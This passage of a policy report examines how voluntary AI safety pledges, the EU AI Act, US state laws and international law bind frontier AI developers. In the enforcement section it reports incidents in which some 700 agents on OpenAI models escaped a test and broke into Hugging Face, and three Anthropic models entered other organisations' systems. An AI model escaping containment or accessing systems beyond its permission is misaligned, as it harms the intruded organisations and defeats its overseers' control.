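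The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could do exactly what it promised in Seoul and still get a low score, such as 20 per cent. The two studies measure different things, and neither involved looking inside a laboratory. Together they suggest that companies usually do something after signing, that they differ widely, and that vague promises lead to documents that satisfy the wording without settling the difficult questions.

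### The White House Accord and a binding alternative

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are also in the Paris group. The Associated Press described an agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

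A commitment to "self-police" is weak for an agreement with a government, because the company sets its own rules, monitors itself and deals with its own breaches. "Robust internal control" is a little more specific, because it means that someone in the company must have the job of checking and that the checks must work. However, "robust" does not set a level of safety, so a company could have excellent controls for enforcing a lax rule.

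The combination of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee resembles American rules on company accounts, especially the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under those rules, auditors follow common standards and a public board inspects their work. An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison. No comparable law supports an AI auditor under a voluntary accord. If the auditor finds that a laboratory skipped its tests, the consequences depend on whom the auditor may tell and whether the laboratory's board chooses to act.

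The US government already has a way to make binding agreements with individual companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller investments in them. When a deal would create a national-security risk, the committee can let it go ahead on condition that the companies sign a mitigation agreement. For example, if an Emirati fund wanted a stake in an American AI laboratory and a seat on its board, the committee might require the laboratory to keep model weights away from the fund, employ a government-approved security officer, and pay for an outside monitor that reports to the agencies.

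Like the accord, this arrangement involves internal rules and an outsider to check them, but a company that breaks a CFIUS agreement can be fined. The maximum penalty is at least $5 million per violation, and higher if the transaction was worth more. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against the telephone company T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly, in breach of an agreement from its merger with Sprint.

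CFIUS gets these terms because the company wants approval that the government can refuse. It has no such leverage over a laboratory with only American investors, and it may address only risks that arise from the foreign transaction. It could protect the weights from the Emirati fund, but it could not use the deal to require general safety testing. Its agreements are also normally confidential, so outsiders usually cannot know what they require, whereas the public can read the Paris Call and complain when a signatory ignores it.

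### How a pledge can acquire legal force

A company that signs a voluntary text may still face legal consequences for breaking it, mostly because of what it tells others about its promise. The most obvious route is consumer-protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If OpenAI advertised that independent experts test every model before release, and they did not, the commission would have a plausible case. The case would be weak if the company had only signed a declaration in Paris to support such tests "where appropriate".

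Privacy law offers a close precedent for using this route internationally. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could voluntarily certify that they followed certain European principles on personal data. Falsely claiming to comply was deceptive under American law, and the Federal Trade Commission brought dozens of cases, mostly over false claims of certification. An American regulator was therefore enforcing promises made largely for the benefit of Europeans. The EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in 2015 because it did not protect Europeans' data adequately, including from American surveillance, but its successors have kept the same method.

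The penalty often comes late. After a first deception, the commission typically obtains an order prohibiting further deception, and fines the company only if it breaks the order. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order, a seven-year gap that would be long in frontier AI.

EU law is more explicit about pledges. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has undertaken to follow. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", the trader must have told consumers it is bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to affect what they buy. The Paris promise to install shutdown mechanisms might be firm and verifiable enough, but the promise to "recognize the importance" of internal monitoring almost certainly is not. It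 is also unclear whether a diplomatic declaration counts as a code of conduct under the directive.

A contract leaves less room for dispute than a pledge. A Dutch ministry buying access to a model could copy the Paris clause on independent evaluation into the contract and delete "where appropriate". If the developer then refused to admit the evaluators, the ministry could terminate the contract or claim damages. The National cites Abu Dhabi's recent agreements with OpenAI as examples of adopting AI with traceability and human accountability. The Emirati customer can enforce those principles where a contract makes them duties.

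Investors have another kind of claim. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. They would have a case if a laboratory claimed in those documents to have a working shutdown mechanism for every internal model and had none. The National reports that when Anthropic prepared to list its shares in November 2026, its prospectus acknowledged risks ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to powerful systems escaping human control.

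The warnings in a prospectus partly protect the company, since investors cannot easily complain about a danger it disclosed. The protection is weaker if the company described something that had already happened as only a possibility. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over general statements of good intentions, and much of the Paris Call consists of such statements. Any damages compensate shareholders for the fall in the share price. If someone used a model to help attack a city, the residents would need a different legal basis for a claim.

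Finally, a legislature can copy the pledge into a statute, as has already happened with the Seoul frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with penalties for not following it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. A company that wrote its framework voluntarily in 2024 may now be fined for ignoring it. Unlike the other routes, this one gives a public authority a general power to act.

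### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to California. Because of the Seoul text, companies wrote frameworks before any statute required them, so legislators could see what a framework looked like and which parts the industry would accept. A company that already pays for outside testing also loses less from a law that makes testing compulsory, and may want one so that its competitors have to pay too. The governments in Paris do not seem to regard the declaration as the last step. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

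The 2023 commitments to the White House are a more mixed precedent. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers above a compute threshold to report their safety tests to the government. The voluntary commitments had quickly led to a binding duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in September 2026 his administration chose another voluntary text.

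Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content of the Paris Call, but that voluntary AI standards had already failed and these would fail too without regulators to follow them up. On this view, a government can sign a pledge to look active while avoiding the harder work of passing a law. A government's interests can also conflict. Canada, for example, had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed with it.

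Some experimental evidence suggests that pledges can weaken demand for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019), American voters, activists and government officials all became less supportive of strict environmental regulation by government when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The experiments measured opinions rather than legislative votes, and pollution is a more familiar problem than a rogue AI agent, so the result may not fully apply to AI.

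The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same holds for AI, the absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call helps anyone who wants binding rules, because no government can plausibly claim that the industry has already agreed to regulate itself. The White House Accord covers most of the leading American developers, including Google and Meta, so it may do more to reduce the pressure for a statute, even though it contains fewer commitments that an outsider could check.

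## How statutes put duties on developers

A regulator usually can't act against a company for breaking a pledge unless a law gives it the power to do so. The EU's AI Act is one such law, covering general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents, test its model, restrict its sales and fine it, even if the company has no office in Europe. The Commission will mainly use these powers on American and Chinese companies, whose governments never agreed to the rules.

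### When the Act covers a foreign developer

The EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once the developer places it on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, whether free or for money. Where the company trained the model or keeps its servers doesn't matter. If G42 trained a model in Abu Dhabi, it would have to comply if it sold access to a hospital in Munich, but not if it sold the model only in the Gulf. Research and prototyping before the launch fall outside the Act, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals.

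A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before the launch. The rule, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a written mandate. For G42, the representative might be a law firm in Vienna. It would keep a copy of the model's technical documentation and answer questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission would thus gain a European address and a set of documents. If the representative had reason to think that G42 was breaking the Act, it would have to end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

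### Duties that depend on computing power

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

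A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack and theft. According to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

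Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. In practice the chips achieve 40 per cent of that, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is about three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of California's. Training passed the EU threshold on the 29th day. To pass California's, the developer would have to run the same chips for 290 days, or use just over 32,000 of them for 90 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a real model between the two thresholds. According to Meta, its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

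Compute is a crude guide to danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual estimate from its size and training data. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. The threshold mainly determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case about a model's risk. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer above it can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

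### Information requests, recalls and fines

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers.

The European Commission normally starts by requesting information from the developer. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself and require the developer to give it access. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can then request measures ranging from better safeguards to withdrawing or recalling the model. Before that, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding through a decision addressed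 to that developer. The promise can then be enforced directly, without the consumer or securities law that most pledges depend on.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores a request to provide information or take measures, or refuses the Commission access to its model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

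The Commission could have trouble collecting a fine from a developer based outside the EU. It can enforce the fine against the company's bank accounts and property in the EU, but American courts traditionally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties. A developer with no European assets and few European customers could refuse to pay and leave the EU market. A recall would also do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

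### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so he may well have seen the letters. Some of the requests covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies.

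The safety questions followed incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July, roughly 700 agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

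On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A legal duty to report is also of limited use when companies do not know what their own agents are doing, which she said is sometimes the case.

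Virkkunen described investigations as something that could still follow these requests, though some news reports already call the requests an investigation. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fine, recall or compulsory evaluation under these rules. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure test environments, which would reduce its currently considerable dependence on what developers tell it. Uuk cites an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, including declarations about how much compute they used.

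The summer's incidents also pose a legal problem for the Commission, because the Act excludes models used only for research or testing before release. A Commission official told journalists that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

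The official's reading is hard to reconcile with the text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, which does not describe an agent breaking into a company's servers. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer was already selling the same model in Europe, or later sold it there. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so it could cover a launched model's conduct in earlier tests. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that the company never releases, and the Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap.

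### Signing part of a code

The Act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to spell them out. The Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the code creates no binding obligations of its own (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI*).

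About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Kroet (2025). On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the list.

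A full signatory can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, which is easier than designing its own measures and persuading the Commission that they are good enough. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they can discuss how to apply the code in a task force that the AI Office chairs. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find the company compliant. Only a harmonised European standard will create a legal presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covers.

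If OpenAI skipped an outside safety test that it had promised under the code, the Commission could fine it only after finding a breach of the Act, not simply for breaking the code. The missing test would be strong evidence of a breach unless OpenAI could show that it had met its duty under the Act in another way.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, objected that the copyright provisions went too far. By signing only the safety chapter it accepted the code's method of proof for evaluation, risk management, incident reports and security. It still owes a copyright policy and a training summary, because the Act requires them, and the Commission's list states that it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

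Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The refusal did not change Meta's legal duties, but as a non-signatory it must present its own means of complying with each one for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. Meta could build on the safety framework it already has from its Seoul commitments.

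Meta's refusal to sign the code could matter for outside testing. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, and its preamble mentions internal or external tests. Virkkunen, however, told ECO and other journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The firmer expectation of outside evaluators comes from the code, so Meta could argue that a rigorous in-house evaluation was adequate. Google would find this harder to argue because it signed the code.

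The EU's code of practice can allow partial signatures because the AI Act binds every company on the market. xAI's partial signature therefore changes only how it proves that it complies with the law. Under a purely voluntary code with the same opt-outs, a company could reject a chapter and owe nothing on that subject. Ukraine's choice of "other appropriate measures" under the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, reduces what it owes the other parties.

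### American states and China

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, so most of developers' statutory duties come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's, takes effect in January 2027. In both states the heaviest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. The hypothetical model trained with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore fall outside both laws, regardless of its developer's revenue.

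| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | What they owe | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
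| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations; a new state office supervises |
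| Illinois, employment law | Employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal | No discriminatory use of AI, and notice to workers | The state's Department of Human Rights |
| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data and content controls; a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |

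California relies mostly on disclosure, and a large developer can set its own risk thresholds. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for such a company, whereas the EU could demand €1.2 billion from a developer with a turnover of €40 billion. The law may still have some effect because it exposes false statements and protects employees who report dangers.

The Illinois employment law, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on the employer, not the AI developer. If an employer in Chicago used a biased OpenAI model to choose staff, the law would make the employer responsible. This approach suits discrimination, which depends on how a business uses a tool, but an employer could hardly test whether the model might help someone build a weapon.

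China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, contain no compute threshold. They cover a modest public chatbot but not a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally. Like the EU, China regulates anyone who serves its market. Its regulators can have a non-compliant foreign service blocked, but the rules do not apply to a Chinese company that offers a model only abroad. The rules focus heavily on political content, unlike the European and Californian laws. If China and the EU agreed that developers must assess models before release, they would also have to agree on the purpose of the assessment.

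### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a statute that displaces conflicting or overlapping state rules, but as of December 2026 it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

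President Trump has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly displace conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency cannot pre-empt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the history). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's law remains in force unless a court or Congress intervenes. But Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Political pressure can also stop bills before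 they become law. Utah's Senate let a frontier-model bill die after the White House called it "unfixable".

The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central subjects of the Californian and New York laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

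Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a federal floor more likely, but they would need Republican votes in both chambers to override a presidential veto. A floor would also create disputes, because a court might have to decide whether a state law with tougher audits but lower fines is weaker than the federal law.

Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. He argues that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave states with strict rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his argument alongside that of Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a proposed three-year bar on state rules. Schruers's point about small businesses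 is somewhat persuasive for rules on everyday products, but much less so for frontier statutes, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. The two men's positions are closer on catastrophic risks, since Fiefia would leave those that cross state lines to the federal government.

If Japan wanted assurance that OpenAI follows its safety framework, California's attorney general would be the official with the clearest power to enforce it. But the attorney general cannot promise Japan anything binding, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

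### Accepting another jurisdiction's rules

A developer that sells worldwide may have to prove much the same thing to several regulators. A jurisdiction can reduce this duplication by treating compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. California's frontier law allows this for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then meets California's reporting requirement by following it. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California's law, so the state can still punish it.

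SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, would also recognise foreign rules. It would protect developers from some liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety protocols and reports, and a developer could meet that condition by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements. Illinois would thus rely on European standards without a treaty with the EU. Critics objected to the protection from liability, which is a separate question from whether recognising EU requirements is sensible.

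The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Article 39 allows testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, but they must apply the EU's rules rather than their own country's. Meta could offer its Californian safety framework as part of its alternative means of compliance, and the Commission might find much of it convincing. But the Commission would be judging evidence about one company, and would not have to treat other companies similarly.

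Full mutual recognition would go further. If the EU and Japan accepted each other's safety evaluations, a developer could have its model tested once, in Tokyo, and launch it in both markets. Each side would then depend on the other's competence. If the Japanese tests were easier, developers would choose Tokyo, so the EU would need a right to inspect the testers' work and suspend the arrangement. Even one-way recognition can be fragile. In data protection, the Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement between the EU and the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement they had negotiated.

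### One standard worldwide, or a missing product

Even without formal recognition, one jurisdiction's rule can spread if companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data-protection law to its customers worldwide. But that spring Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the law would not cover them.

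Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its main AI features in the EU that year because of competition rules for large platforms, then released most of them there in 2025. These cases mostly concerned privacy and competition law, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act. Schruers's warning about services leaving American states with strict laws is a prediction, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

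How far a legal duty is likely to spread beyond its jurisdiction depends on how easily a developer can separate its markets. A developer can switch off a feature for users in France or write a special notice for them. Training a separate, safer version of a frontier model for Europe would be expensive, and the results of tests done to meet EU requirements also apply to the same model in Japan. Duties on testing and security should therefore spread further than duties on notices or product features. The large developers each publish a single safety framework for all their markets, which is consistent with this argument, although many wrote theirs to meet the Seoul commitments before the EU could enforce any such duties.

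### The American objection

The Trump administration sees European enforcement as an attack on American companies. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. Trump later complained that Europe's digital rules discriminate against American companies and spare Chinese ones. American critics also object that the European Commission calculates fines on worldwide turnover, so a company could pay a penalty based on its sales in the United States.

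The Commission replies that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory and that the rules apply to everyone who sells there, including European companies such as Mistral. Its August requests to Chinese companies counter Trump's specific complaint, at least at this early stage. Virkkunen told ECO that several American states are also investigating the incidents. EU competition law has long based fines on worldwide turnover too, because a fine based only on European sales might be too small to matter to a global company.

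The objection that the Act discriminates against American developers is stronger when it concerns the rules' effects rather than their wording. The Act treats American, Chinese and European developers alike, but a rule for the most capable models will mostly affect Americans while they make most of those models. That alone is not discrimination, just as a safety rule for large passenger jets is not aimed at Boeing and Airbus. It would start to look like discrimination if the Commission fined OpenAI over an escaped agent and ignored a similar incident at Mistral or Alibaba. Outsiders cannot yet check whether enforcement is even-handed, because there have been no fines so far and the recipients of most requests are still secret.

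## Whether outsiders can be legally bound

The EU can fine OpenAI because the company sells in Europe, but it cannot impose a duty on the US government in the same way. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party, called a third state, without that state's consent. If China stayed out of the imaginary testing treaty between the United States, the EU and the United Arab Emirates, it could let DeepSeek release an untested model without breaching the treaty.

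The parties could try to bind China in four other ways. They could get its written acceptance, show that the testing duty had become customary law, hold China to a public promise it had made, or obtain a decision from the UN Security Council. Each requires China to consent at some point, or at least not to object. Even without an AI treaty, every state has some duties towards others under general international law, but these are much vaguer than a duty to test.

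### Written acceptance and custom

Under Article 35, a treaty can create a duty for an outsider if the parties intend it to and the outsider expressly accepts the duty in writing. China, for example, could remain outside a treaty and accept only its clause on reporting incidents. Under Article 37, China and the parties would then all have to agree to change or end that duty, unless they had arranged otherwise. Many treaties let a party leave by giving notice, so an outsider that accepted a clause without an exit could find it harder to end that duty than a member would.

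A treaty can give an outsider rights more easily than duties. Under Article 36, an outsider counts as agreeing to a right until it indicates otherwise. The testing treaty could therefore entitle Ghana to warnings about dangerous models even if Ghana signed nothing. The parties could attach conditions, such as confidentiality, that Ghana would have to meet if it used the right.

Article 38 recognises that a treaty's rule can also bind outsiders as custom, but this is hard to prove. In the leading case, from 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany was bound by a rule on dividing the seabed, from a convention it had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice required extensive and nearly uniform practice, including by the states that the rule particularly affected, and evidence that states followed the rule from a sense of legal duty. It ruled against Denmark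 and the Netherlands. For frontier AI, the particularly affected states would surely include the United States and China. Even if a custom did form, a state that had persistently objected while it was forming could usually stay outside it.

El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* describes an emerging global law in the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention, UNESCO's recommendation and the standards of other bodies, which increasingly address the same subjects. This overlap is some evidence of agreement on good policy. But most of these texts are voluntary, and following a voluntary text does not show that a government considers itself legally obliged to do so.

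*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It bases this on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible, and on the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. The argument would apply to China without a new treaty.

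The argument has two weak points. Courts have not settled whether precaution is a general rule of international law, and the paper acknowledges that the legal limits of precaution remain disputed. It is also unclear how far a state must protect the lives of people abroad, and China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, although the right also exists in customary law. Even if the argument succeeds, a duty to reduce a risk does not specify a test or a compute threshold. The argument would therefore help much more against a government that did nothing than against one that chose weaker measures than the AI treaty's.

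### A public promise by one state

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The next year the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. In the Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France because France had made them publicly and intending to be bound. No other state had to accept them or give anything in return. The court then ended the cases because it considered that the two countries had got what they wanted.

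Such a promise covers only what it states. New Zealand went back to the court in 1995 when France was about to resume underground tests, and lost because the earlier case concerned atmospheric tests. The court has also refused to treat loose remarks as promises. In 1986 it found that Mali's president had not bound his country when he told a journalist that Mali would accept a commission's decision on its border.

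If Xi Jinping told the UN that no Chinese laboratory would release a frontier model without state testing, the statement could bind China, provided he worded it as a firm undertaking. A general commitment to safe AI would not. Nor would a promise by DeepSeek's chief executive, because only someone who can represent the state, normally its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, can bind it this way.

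### A decision of the Security Council

Members of the UN agreed in its Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council can order measures once it has found a threat to international peace, and it has occasionally used this power to legislate for every state. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires all states to outlaw the making, acquisition and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors. India, Israel and Pakistan had to comply although they had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, then a Council member, disliked the Council acting as a legislature but voted in favour.

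Resolution 1540 already covers a small part of frontier AI. It requires every state to prohibit terrorist groups from using a model to build a biological weapon, and to prohibit others from helping them. It does not require states to test models for that danger before release. A new resolution could add that requirement, and there is some demand for it. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the Council on 23 September 2026 to support common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents.

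The main obstacle is that any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to Business Today's *Poorly managed AI poses existential risk*. This does not quite rule out a resolution like 1540, which works mostly through national laws. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation but criticised states that band together to keep a technological lead. The Council could therefore impose testing on Ghana or the Emirates much more easily than on the United States and China, which have most of the laboratories.

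### What a signatory owes before it ratifies

The United States, Canada and Japan have signed the Council of Europe's convention but not ratified it. For now, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention therefore forbids them to defeat the treaty's object and purpose but does not require them to carry out the treaty. Lawyers disagree over whether a breach of Article 18 requires bad faith or only a sufficiently harmful effect.

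What a state must avoid doing after signing a treaty but before ratifying it depends on the kind of treaty. The United States and China have signed the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty but not ratified it, and it is still not in force. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council, including both countries, declared that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty consists mainly of one ban, which a single explosion would break completely. A treaty that banned training a certain kind of AI model could be similar, because a signatory that trained one would have it permanently.

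The Council of Europe's convention mostly requires continuing measures, so a signatory could repeal an AI safety law without defeating the treaty. To defeat it, the signatory would have to do something more lasting, such as signing a 20-year contract guaranteeing OpenAI that people harmed by its models could not complain to any authority.

A signatory can end the duty by sending a letter. President Clinton signed the statute of the International Criminal Court, but sixteen months later, in May 2002, the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to join the court and therefore had no legal obligations from the signature. The Trump administration sent a similar letter about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. The Vienna Convention sets no notice period, so a letter to the Council of Europe could free the United States from the duty at once. Kratsios's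 remark at the UN probably did not end the duty, because he was not clearly talking about the Council of Europe's convention.

The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified the convention, so they cannot end the duty just by announcing that they no longer intend to join. Their duty lasts until the convention enters into force, unless that takes unduly long.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

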